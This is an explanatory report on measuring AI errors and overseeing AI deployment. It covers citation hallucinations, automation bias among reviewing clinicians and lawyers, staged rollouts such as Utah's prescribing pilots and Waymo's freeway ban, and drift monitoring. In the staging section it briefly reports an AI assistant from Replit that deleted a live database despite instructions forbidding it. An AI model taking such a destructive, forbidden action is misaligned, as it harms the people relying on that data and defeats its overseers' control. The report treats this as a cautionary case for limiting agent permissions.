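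Liu, Rao, Jin and Fan measured citations from systems that date from 2025 or earlier, and faults that were common then may be rarer now. That isn't certain, though, because the error rate fell to about 1% with GPT-4o and rose again with GPT-5.1.

The tasks also differ. The Stanford researchers asked for short literature reviews. A court filing needs a precedent that fits particular facts, and if no famous case fits, the model has to recall an obscure one or say that it has none. In a separate test of 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models declined to answer more often when asked about a nonexistent paper or artwork than about a real but obscure one. They suggest that a model has usually seen some traces of the obscure item, which makes it more likely to guess. Kalai and colleagues' account of why models guess predicts the same pattern.

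Rates are much lower on easy topics. In a chart from OpenAI, five of its models, including o3 and GPT-5 with reasoning, had hallucination rates from 0.6% to 5.7% when answering general factual questions with web browsing switched on. Fan and colleagues point out that such tests tend to use topics that the web covers extensively.

The result also depends on what counts as an error. One of the tests in OpenAI's chart is LongFact, whose standard grader compares each claim with web search results. A true claim with an irrelevant citation would pass that grader but fail HalluHard. A test like LongFact may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether an answer is true, but a pharmacist who has to verify the answer from its citation needs one like HalluHard.

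Most importantly, a real reference may not support the claim it is cited for. If a newer model stopped inventing references but used real ones no better than GPT-5.2 did with search, nearly half of its claims on HalluHard's research questions would still fail. The newest models may well use their sources better too, but a low rate of invented references is not evidence that they do. The hospital should therefore report both the share of its assistant's citations that lead to a real entry and the share of claims that the cited entry supports.

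### Can another model catch the errors?

Checking whether sources support the claims that cite them takes people a long time. Fan and colleagues' two annotators needed about ten hours for about 120 claims. A model that checks citations would save much of that work, and Liu and colleagues built a test of how well models do this.

The researchers took 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT, and planted errors of all five kinds in half of them. They added 300 statements in which a language model had summarised a court decision, and checked each by hand. Only 42 were correct. The checking model could search CourtListener and the web, open decisions and search within them. It then had to list every faulty reference, quotation or statement about what a court decided.

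Liu and colleagues scored these pieces of text, not whole citations or documents. A flag counted as right if the flagged text contained the faulty text or formed part of it. The F1 score combines precision, the share of flags that were right, with recall, the share of errors caught:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Caught: source does not exist | 100% | 93.5% |
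| Caught: details do not match | 100% | 83.8% |
| Caught: wrong page | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Caught: altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Caught: source does not support the claim | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Recall, all errors | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Precision | 40.8% | 76.1% |
| F1 | 55.0% | 68.8% |

Opus 4.8, which ran in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, has the better F1 score because it raised far fewer false alarms. But it missed more than a third of the errors, including a third of the unsupported claims. F1 weights precision and recall equally, which doesn't suit a hospital where a missed overdose is the main danger, or an office with nobody to review the flags. GPT-5 without any search tools caught only 58.2% of the errors, so access to sources mattered a lot.

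About six in ten of GPT-5's flags were false alarms, and the proportion would probably be higher on real documents, because Liu and colleagues' data contain an error in about a quarter of citations, far more than a typical draft. GPT-5 raised roughly 40 false alarms for every 100 sound citations. In a draft with 1,000 citations, of which 66 are fabricated (the rate in GPT-5.1's drafts) and the rest are sound, GPT-5 would catch all 66 but raise about 370 false alarms, so only around 15% of its flags would be right. Opus 4.8 would catch about 58 and raise about 60 false alarms. These figures are rough because a model might flag several pieces of text in one citation.

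Many false alarms came from gaps in the CourtListener archive. Of the 132 genuine citations in the test that could not be found there, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 87 as faulty, GPT-5 flagged 33 and Opus 4.8 flagged 14. The better checkers looked for the case elsewhere before judging the citation. Some apparent false alarms were the lawyers' own mistakes, such as a wrong volume number. GPT-5 found more than ten of these, and Liu and colleagues corrected their answer key.

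Missing page numbers explain part of the poor result on wrong pages. About a fifth of the decisions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. But models still struggled when Verma removed that obstacle by giving them the text of the cited page. Fourteen configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google caught 93% to 100% of citations to an unrelated case. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

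Some of those misses may not be errors, because a neighbouring page can support the same point. Three legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels on 88% of a small sample from the opinions and 84% from the briefs. They disagreed too rarely for disputed labels to explain a miss rate of around half.

A stricter checker catches more errors but also rejects more good citations. On the court opinions, Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged 4.1% of valid citations and caught 36.5% of the wrong pages, while GPT-4o wrongly flagged 34.9% of valid citations and caught 60.6% of the wrong pages. When Verma told the models to verify that the cited page itself supported the point, they caught 10 to 28 percentage points more of the wrong pages in opinions, but also wrongly flagged more valid citations.

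The hospital can avoid most of this difficulty by storing one short, numbered entry for each drug, so there are no page numbers to get wrong. An ordinary program can check the entry number and any quotation, which leaves a checking model only to judge whether the entry supports the answer. A pharmacist can check that judgment in seconds by reading the two-line entry.

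## How many errors does human review catch?

A pharmacist who reads each answer before a nurse acts on it could catch errors that the confidence score and citation checks miss. Pharmacists have information about a patient that the assistant lacks, and they tend to make different mistakes from a language model. If the assistant gets 5% of answers wrong and the pharmacist catches 80% of those, 1% of answers will still be wrong. Review also makes a named person responsible for the result.

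The 80% is an assumption, though, and experiments with doctors suggest that the real figure can be much lower.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite evidence against it. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described it in aviation and later in hospitals. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites an influential account by Parasuraman and Manzey, who attributed the bias to how people divide their limited attention.

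*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the rest, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

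Training in AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, they worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o, which about 70% did. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or ones with serious planted errors. The physicians who received the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

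That trial compared bad advice with good advice, so part of the gap may reflect the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations made diagnoses significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

### A catch rate from real decisions

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports enough detail to calculate how many errors reviewers caught. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question alone, they saw the answer from CORA, a retrieval-augmented assistant, along with its cited sources. They judged whether the sources supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

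With CORA, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. But the published counts imply that CORA was wrong in only 92 of the 736 decisions, and the table shows what happened in those.

| When CORA was wrong, the physician… | No source seemed to support CORA | At least one source seemed to support it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| had the right answer and kept it | 23 | 8 | 31 |
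| had the right answer and gave it up | 2 | 15 | 17 |
| had a wrong answer from the start | 21 | 23 | 44 |
| Total | 46 | 46 | 92 |

The physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases, a catch rate of 34%. Automation bias explains only some of the misses. In 44 cases the physician had answered wrongly before seeing CORA's answer, and even a sceptical reviewer can miss an error on a subject they don't know well. The other 17 misses are a clearer sign of deference, because the physician abandoned a correct answer after seeing CORA's.

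The physicians caught half of CORA's errors when no cited source seemed to support them, but only 8 of 46 (17%) when at least one did. These numbers are small, and the study did not randomly assign the convincing sources, so the errors they accompanied may have been harder to recognise anyway. It also had no group that reconsidered the questions without CORA. Still, a hospital should not assume that adding citations makes its reviewers better at rejecting wrong answers.

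Some reviewers do much better. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists examined lung tissue with and without an AI model. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings, and the study attributed harm to a pathologist adopting the model's error in only 12. One possible reason is that pathologists can check the model's prediction against the tissue, whereas CORA's users had only a written question and a few sources.

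### Errors that reach the courts

Court filings provide real-world evidence. Lawyers have a duty to check what they sign, and their opponents have a strong reason to look for mistakes.

Liu and colleagues identified over 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, partly by using a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. Charlotin had found 2,334 cases involving AI-generated falsehoods by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

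To calculate an error rate from that total, Charlotin would also need to know how many filings people wrote with AI. The count of errors is also incomplete. According to Charlotin's own description, reproduced in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the database covers legal decisions, not every fake citation. An invented case enters it only if somebody notices the fake, a court issues a decision and Charlotin finds that decision. Decisions are easier to find in the United States because court records there are more accessible.

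The database also can't show how often review works, because a lawyer who deletes an invented case before filing leaves no public trace. Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves, so many of the filings probably had no professional reviewer.

It is also unclear whether such filings are becoming more common. Liu and colleagues described their number as steadily growing, but Charlotin's quarterly count fell from 462 to 435 to 376 over the first three quarters of 2026, with 117 logged so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools, which is plausible, especially since AI use appears to be rising. In a survey cited by Hicks, 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. But lawyers may also be checking more carefully,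 or opponents may be missing subtler errors, such as a real case cited for something it doesn't say.

### Review that existed on paper

In January 2026, lawyers from Richards, Layton & Finger filed a brief in a Delaware dispute over legal fees. Five days later, the opposing lawyers told the court that the brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal principles. Richard Rollo, who signed the brief, admitted using generative AI to revise it without verifying the citations, and attributed the oversight to a paralegal's review.

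Rollo filed a corrected brief the next day. In a July order in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, the judge, Will (2026), found that the correction had removed the quotation marks but kept the false statements of law. For example, the corrected brief still cited a real decision, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, for a principle about the financial interests of fiduciaries that the decision does not contain. Will held that lawyers can't delegate the duty to verify to a paralegal, "much less" to an AI program.

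According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the firm already required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, more than 200 employees had completed AI ethics training, and Rollo chaired the firm's AI subcommittee. Rollo gave the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without verifying the cases himself. The court fined him $2,500 but did not penalise the firm, as Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026) also records. Will spared the firm because of its safeguards, although they had failed to keep the errors out of the brief.

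In a similar failure, Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the best-known American law firms, apologised to a New York bankruptcy judge in April 2026 for a filing with AI-generated errors. The firm instructed its lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything", according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*. Mukunda (2026) writes in *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype* that the lawyers had not followed the firm's AI policy and that a second review also missed the errors.

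Several people can sign a document without any of them checking it. In *Lexos v. Overstock*, a patent case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found that all five lawyers for one side had broken the rules by signing filings that contained fabricated and misrepresented legal authorities. Nobody had confirmed the AI-generated citations before filing.

### Better systems and less careful reviewers

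Review may also get worse as the AI system gets better. The share of answers with an error after review is

remaining errors = error rate × (1 − share caught)

The table compares two systems, with invented catch rates.

| | Older system | Better system |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with an error | 5% | 1% |
| Errors the reviewer catches | 80% | 30% |
| Answers with an error after review | 1% | 0.7% |

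With the older system, the reviewer sees an error about once in 20 answers and has good reason to stay alert. With the better system, the reviewer sees one only once in 100 answers, and may start to skim after weeks of correct answers. The better system makes a fifth as many errors, but the number that get past review falls by less than a third.

In this example the better system still leaves fewer errors after review, and even if the reviewer caught nothing, only 1% of answers would be wrong, the same as with the older system. A smaller improvement could leave more errors than the older system did. If the error rate fell only to 2.5% and the catch rate still dropped to 30%, 1.75% of answers would be wrong after review.

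None of the experiments above compared reviewers' catch rates at different error rates, so they can't confirm that the catch rate falls this steeply. The lung pathology trial is some evidence against it, because the model there was wrong in only 2.3% of readings and pathologists still seldom adopted its errors. But people in a trial know they are being studied, and a pharmacist on a night shift a year after launch may be less careful. The hospital therefore has to measure its own reviewers' catch rate, and do so again after each major improvement to the assistant.

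### What checking costs

Each error also takes longer to catch with a better system. At three minutes per answer, a pharmacist needs 50 hours to review 1,000 answers. In that time, the pharmacist catches 40 errors from the older system in the table, or one every 75 minutes, but only 3 from the better system, or about one every 17 hours.

Checking can also cancel out the time that AI saves. For a piece of written work,

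time with AI = time to request a draft + time to check it + share of drafts redone × time to do the work by hand

Suppose a lawyer takes an hour to write a memo without AI. Requesting an AI draft takes 5 minutes, and one draft in ten is so poor that the lawyer has to write the memo from scratch. If checking each draft takes 30 minutes, the average memo takes 5 + 30 + 0.1 × 60 = 41 minutes, a saving of 19. If checking takes 55 minutes, the average is 66 minutes, which is slower than working without AI. Using AI saves time on average only if checking takes less than 49 minutes.

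Thorough checking can easily take that long. Annotators in Fan and colleagues' citation study spent about five minutes on each claim. At that pace, checking an answer with 36 claims, the average for GPT-5 in one format of Jin and colleagues' medical test, would take three hours.

Slow checking can still be worthwhile if it produces better work. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which physicians who used GPT-4 to decide how to manage patients scored higher than those without it but took longer. A hospital might accept the extra time for a difficult case, but it would make little sense for a routine dose that a nurse can look up in a minute.

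When lawyers don't check AI-generated citations, the work passes to opposing lawyers, law clerks and judges. Liu and colleagues found that lawyers already give lack of time as a reason for not checking. People who represent themselves are in a worse position, because they often have no subscription to a legal database and may not know that AI can invent cases.

Even conscientious reviewers can miss errors when they lack time. In a Delaware patent case reported in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a local lawyer said he had received a brief at the last minute. The judge found that he and two other lawyers had violated conduct rules, but fined only the other two. People also accept an AI system's output more readily when it is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Reviewers therefore probably miss the hardest-to-find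 errors most often.

### What improves review

Showing the relevant source text next to each claim saves reviewers from searching for it. Farzi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which highlighted source text reduced the time legal experts spent editing and increased their trust. Their own prototype, which they have not yet tested in a user trial, links each sentence of a summary to witness testimony and marks gaps. In one example, a summary mentions a $10 million life insurance policy, while the linked testimony gives the amount but does not mention life insurance.

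More trust is an improvement only if the passage deserves it. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study looked at and rated the sources, yet usually gave up a right answer when a source seemed to support a wrong one. The hospital could ask its pharmacists a more specific question than whether the source supports the answer, such as "Does this entry apply to a patient with an eGFR of 25?" Explanations of how the AI reached its answer seem less promising. In a randomised study cited in *AI Consilium*, biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

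There is only weak evidence that reviewers make better final decisions when they record their own judgment before seeing the AI's. A pharmacist who writes down a dose before seeing the assistant's answer can't be influenced by it at that point, but may be afterward. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested ways for 70 clinicians to work with AI on diagnoses. According to *AI Consilium*, clinicians did better than with conventional resources whether the AI gave its opinion first or second, but neither arrangement clearly beat the AI working alone. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study all answered first, and they still abandoned 17 of the 48 right answers that CORA contradicted.

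The more useful product of this method may be a record of disagreements. If the pharmacist and the assistant give different doses, the hospital can require a second pharmacist to decide, so that the first can't quietly switch to the assistant's answer. In Chanda and colleagues' study, this rule would have alerted someone else to all 17 abandoned answers. It would not have helped when the physician and the system made the same mistake. It also requires the pharmacist to do the full work every time, so it suits only the most dangerous drugs.

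**Warnings about particular answers.** The best direct evidence comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. They assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases, far more than a hospital would tolerate. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic light, based on the average rating from three language models of different families.

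The group with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, with a 95% range of 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit could be small. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so we can't tell which of them helped. Three models that share a blind spot would give a wrong answer a green light, which might make a reviewer even less careful.

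**Seeded errors.** The hospital can have its pharmacists write wrong answers and mix them into the review queue, with software that stops those answers from reaching a nurse. If reviewers catch 40 of 50, their estimated catch rate is 80%, give or take 11 points. The trials above also used planted errors to measure physicians.

Seeding may also keep reviewers alert, though none of those trials tested this. Suppose the assistant makes 10 errors in 1,000 answers. Adding 40 answers with seeded errors would give a reviewer 4% more to read, but an error would appear about every 21 answers instead of every 100. If that raised the catch rate from 30% back to 80%, the real errors left after review would fall from 7 to 2. The seeded errors have to resemble real ones, because reviewers who learn to spot obvious fakes may still miss a plausible wrong interval with a genuine citation.

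**Reviewing fewer answers.** The hospital can also send pharmacists only the answers that are uncertain or could do severe harm. In the earlier invented example, the assistant would get 32 of 1,000 questions wrong, and 22 of those errors were among the 100 answers with confidence below 90%. More than one in five of those 100 answers is wrong. If errors this frequent keep the catch rate at 80%, a pharmacist who reads only those answers catches about 18 errors, and 14 of the 32 remain. A pharmacist who reads all 1,000 answers and catches half of the errors leaves 16, after reading ten times as many answers.

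The 10 errors the assistant was confident about would reach nurses without review. For drugs where a wrong dose could kill, the hospital should therefore send every answer to a pharmacist, however confident the assistant is.

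## How should deployment be staged and monitored?

A hospital can test its dosage assistant and have pharmacists review the answers, but it won't know how well the assistant works on a busy ward until nurses use it. The hospital should therefore introduce the assistant in stages, giving it more freedom only as evidence from real use builds up.

### From silent running to sampling

In silent running, also called shadow mode, the assistant receives nurses' real questions while pharmacists continue to answer them. Nurses don't see the assistant's answers, so even a tenfold overdose harms nobody. A program compares each dose with the pharmacist's, and a second pharmacist reviews the disagreements. At 200 questions a day, a 5% disagreement rate produces 300 disagreements a month, which take 15 hours to review at three minutes each. The second pharmacist should also review a random sample of the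 agreements, because both answers may be wrong if they rely on last year's drug list.

A pilot with real users is needed to learn how nurses would use the answers and whether they would supply a kidney result when the assistant asked for one, because silent running can't show either. The limits in the table are illustrative.

| Stage | What happens | Evidence for moving on | What should reverse the move |
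|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The assistant answers real questions, but no nurse sees the answers | No severe error in 299 questions about high-risk drugs | A severe error restarts the count after the repair |
| Limited pilot | One ward uses the assistant, and a pharmacist approves every answer | No severe error in another 299 such questions; reviewers catch at least 80% of planted errors | A severe error, or a fall in the reviewers' catch rate |
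| Wider use | Nurses act directly on routine answers; pharmacists check a sample, and every answer about the most dangerous drugs | For each further ward, an error rate within the agreed limit | A severe error that reaches a patient, a rising error rate or an untested change |

Testing 299 answers without finding a severe error supports a severe error rate below 1%. That is enough to start a pilot in which a pharmacist reviews every answer, but not enough to end that review for the most dangerous drugs. The pilot's error count also depends on how many errors the reviewers catch. If they catch 80% of errors and report 20, the assistant probably made about 25.

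The hospital should set these limits before launch and name someone with the authority to switch the assistant off. Otherwise, the people who championed the project will decide whether a month of poor results is serious enough to act on.

Organisations should expand an agent's permissions in stages, as well as its number of users. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Pan and colleagues advise organisations to specify an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but to restrict its authority as if it were an untrusted account. An agent could first propose actions for a person to approve, then take actions that staff can undo, and only later, if ever, take irreversible ones.

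### Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026 Nolla Health began offering AI-issued acne prescriptions in Utah under an agreement with the state. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the AI may prescribe only low-risk treatments that patients apply to the skin. It must block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. The office calls these rules hard stops. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the pilot's limits legally binding by barring Nolla from using its exemption for any service outside the approved proposal.

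ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) sets out the company's three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. This lasts at least four weeks.
2. For up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. This lasts at least eight weeks.
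3. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or a referral.

To advance to the next stage, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, no missed hard stops and written approval from the state. If a severe event occurs, Nolla must report it within 24 hours and return to the stage in which physicians review every prescription.

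If the first 100 prescriptions contained no errors, the result would support an error rate below about 3%. With 500 error-free prescriptions, the limit falls to about 0.6%, or 60 errors in 10,000. Rare harms could easily be missed, since a serious reaction that affects 1 patient in 1,000 has a 61% chance of affecting none of 500 patients. The limits assume that Nolla doesn't change the system in the meantime and that later patients resemble the early ones.

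The agreement threshold is a much weaker standard than an error-free record. An AI that agrees with physicians on 93% of cases in the long run has a 29% chance of reaching 95% in a sample of 100. If it gets exactly 95 out of 100, its true rate of disagreement could be as high as 10%. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of correctness, because two good dermatologists may choose different creams, and an AI and a physician may agree on the wrong prescription.

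The rule about hard stops may be the most important safeguard, but the first 100 patients may hardly test it. If ten of them should trigger a hard stop and all ten do, that supports only a miss rate below 26%. Nolla can get much better evidence by running hundreds of invented patients through the rules before launch, although even perfect rules depend on patients answering truthfully about pregnancy.

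Sampling in the third stage can also miss errors. If the AI writes five bad prescriptions in a month and none causes a reported problem, a 10% sample has only a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of including any of them. The chance reaches 90% at 22 bad prescriptions.

For mild acne, these gaps are probably acceptable, because most errors would cause little harm and a patient can stop using a cream. Utah was stricter with Legion Health, whose AI renews existing psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the AI must agree with physicians on over 98% of the first 250 requests, which physicians review before renewal, and on over 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards.

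The state also tightened its first such pilot, in which the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for nearly 200 medications. The pilot was originally going to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, or little more than one per drug. The state now requires 250 for each group of medications, which is the same remedy as stratifying a test.

### Waymo's operating envelope

Self-driving car companies call the operating envelope an operational design domain, which covers places, road types and conditions. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved a larger domain for Waymo in Northern California on 21 November 2025. Most of the trouble that followed on freeways came from roadworks, which a map can't list in advance.

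Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public that November, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). It suspended them in May 2026 after several cars drove into sections closed for construction. The company recalled more than 3,800 cars, and ABC7 News' *10 freeway closure* reports at least 13 such incidents. Freeway rides resumed on 29 July.

Three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, as the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports. Another appeared to try to get around a highway patrol traffic break. California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). The restriction will last until Waymo shows it has taken effective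 corrective action.

Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that Waymo stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them but kept operating on other roads in all 13 of its areas. Freeway testing continues with trained specialists, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). Waymo has therefore gone back a stage on freeways without closing the whole service.

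The company's overall safety record is nevertheless good. In an analysis that Fortune reported in November 2026, Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. The large distance makes this strong evidence about ordinary driving, although Waymo did the analysis and chose the comparison itself.

The average cannot show that the cars are safe on freeways. Suppose, hypothetically, that human drivers would have had 95 injury crashes on city streets and 5 on freeways. If Waymo had 8 on streets and 10 on freeways, it would have 82% fewer crashes overall but twice as many on freeways. A regulator therefore needs results for each part of the envelope. The record is also too short to settle much about deaths. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have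 had only about three deaths in that distance.

The freeway ban also doesn't show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers. Waymo says the November incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and people drive into roadworks too. Nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing how many closures the cars handled correctly. The errors by three cars at one closure may have come from a single fault rather than three independent ones.

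But a crash count leaves out near misses, and a car that drives among construction workers could kill someone. The failure had also recurred after a recall, and every car running the same software may share it. The DMV could conclude that the repair had not worked without waiting for an injury.

### What to log

A pharmacist who investigates a wrong answer needs enough information to reconstruct it. For each question, the hospital should record:

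- the question, the answer, the time and the ward
- the versions of the model, the instructions and the drug list
- the passages the search found, the tools the assistant called and what they returned
- the confidence score, and whether the assistant referred the question
- the reviewer's decision and the dose the patient received

The log will contain patients' details, so it needs the same protection as a medical record.

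Failure counts need a measure of exposure, and the best measure is the number of chances to fail in that way. Pan and colleagues suggest miles, hours of work or tool calls, depending on the system. Total miles would be a poor choice for Waymo's problem because most miles contain no roadworks. If the cars had encountered, hypothetically, 5,000 closures, the 13 known entries would give a rate of 2.6 per 1,000 closures. Dividing by all 270 million miles gives about one per 20 million miles, which sounds negligible.

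Voluntary incident reports are useful for finding causes but not for calculating rates. When incident stories lack exposure data, Pan and colleagues use them only to classify failures. If nurses report 4 errors in March and 12 in April, the assistant may have become worse, or the hospital may have made reporting easier. A random sample of answers, marked for errors, can help distinguish the two.

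Referral targets can distort the log, because a supplier that earns more when its assistant refers fewer questions has a reason to make the assistant answer when it should not. Utah's office requires companies to treat a referral as the system working correctly, and it writes its agreements so that companies gain nothing by referring less. It also uses independent auditors to check the companies' figures.

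### Detecting drift

Drift is a change over time that makes old test results less relevant. The questions may change, as when a new ward starts using the assistant, or the right answers may change, as when a guideline lowers a dose. The hospital needs different checks for each kind of change.

A program can detect a change in the questions before anyone marks an answer. Suppose 80 of 4,000 questions in January concern drugs or patients outside the list, and 140 of 4,000 do in March. That rise, from 2% to 3.5%, is about four times the standard error of the difference, so it is unlikely to be chance. The hospital should find out who is asking, then extend the envelope after testing or block those questions. To detect a change in the right answers, the pharmacists have to compare the assistant's answers with current sources.

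The hospital needs an error-rate limit that triggers an investigation. Suppose pharmacists check 1,000 randomly chosen answers a month and normally find three errors. If they investigate whenever they find eight or more, they will have a false alarm about once every seven years. But if the true rate doubles to six per 1,000, they have only a 26% chance of reaching that limit in any given month.

Pan and colleagues recommend sequential monitoring, which accumulates evidence from month to month. One common version, the cumulative sum, uses this rule:

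new score = max(0, old score + this month's errors − 4.5)

The 4.5 is halfway between the normal count of three and the doubled count of six. If the next four months bring 5, 6, 7 and 6 errors, the score after each month is 0.5, 2, 4.5 and 6. With an alarm at 5, the hospital would investigate in the fourth month, although no single month reached eight errors. The hospital can choose the alarm level by simulating normal months and finding a score they rarely reach. A severe error should trigger an investigation immediately, whatever the score.

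### Reporting failures and correcting them

Engineers call the process that turns incidents into repairs a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system, or FRACAS. Suppose a nurse reports that the assistant gave last year's interval for corvamycin, the invented antibiotic. The hospital would then:

1. Protect patients. Staff block answers about corvamycin and find everyone who may have received the wrong dose.
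2. Preserve the evidence. They save the log entry and the exact versions of the model and documents.
3. Find the cause. The log shows that the search returned an expired entry because nobody rebuilt the index after the last revision.
4. Repair it. Someone rebuilds the index, and a program now blocks the assistant whenever the index is older than the list.
5. Verify the repair. Pharmacists test every entry that changed in the revision, not only corvamycin.
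6. Watch for recurrence. The case stays open until live answers show that the failure has stopped.

Pan and colleagues classify failures at four levels to help investigators find the cause. A technical component may fail, as the index did here. An agent may run its steps badly, for example by skipping a check or retrying without limit. An agent may also act outside its authority. Finally, the arrangement of several agents and people may let an error spread. One incident can involve several levels. The hospital also had a governance failure, because nobody was responsible for rebuilding the index.

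Waymo's experience shows how hard the last two steps can be. The company paused freeway rides, recalled its cars and resumed the rides, but its cars were entering closures again within about 14 weeks. If cars enter one in every 1,000 closures they encounter, it takes about 30,000 closures without an entry to show that a repair has cut the rate to one in 10,000. Simulations and staged closures on a test track can supply many of these if they resemble real roadworks.

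### Retesting after a change

A change to any part of the system can affect answers that nobody meant to alter, as happened when Tsiokos retrained small networks. Pan and colleagues treat every software or policy change as a repair that needs new evidence, including changes a self-updating system makes to itself.

| Change | What it could break | What to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Anything, including skills the update did not target | The whole test, then silent running beside the old version |
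| Reworded instructions | Warnings, units and the decision to refer | The whole test, with extra ambiguous and unanswerable questions |
| Revised drug list | Answers about changed drugs, if the search still finds old entries | Every changed entry and a sample of unchanged ones |
| New or altered tool | Calculations and queries that depend on its format | Questions that use the tool, including runs in which it fails |

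A regression test runs the same questions through the old and new versions to find answers that have become worse. Suppose the old version gets 480 of 500 questions right and the new one gets 485.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 470 | 10 |
| Old version wrong | 15 | 5 |

The total rose by five, but this is weak evidence of improvement. If the versions were equally good, the 25 changed results would split at least this unevenly about 42% of the time. The ten new errors matter more. If one of them is a tenfold overdose, the hospital should reject the update even though the total rose. The hospital should also run each changed question several times on both versions, since some of the differences may be random.

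Each confirmed failure on the wards should add a question to the test set, along with a few variants so that the supplier can't simply fix one wording. The set can also include Rabanser and colleagues' robustness tests, because an update may make the assistant worse at coping with renamed data fields or a tool that times out.

The hospital should keep the old version ready in case it has to switch back. With a rented model, that may be impossible once the supplier retires the old version, so the contract should require notice of changes and a period when both versions are available.

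### What the law requires

As of December 2026, organisations face both binding duties and official advice. The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its strictest duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. These include some systems used in hiring, education and access to essential services, and AI in certain regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. It sets no minimum score, but providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and which metrics they used. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and those that keep learning must limit the risk of biased outputs feeding back into their training. Other articles require providers to monitor systems after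 sale and report serious incidents, and organisations that use the systems to monitor their operation and keep logs.

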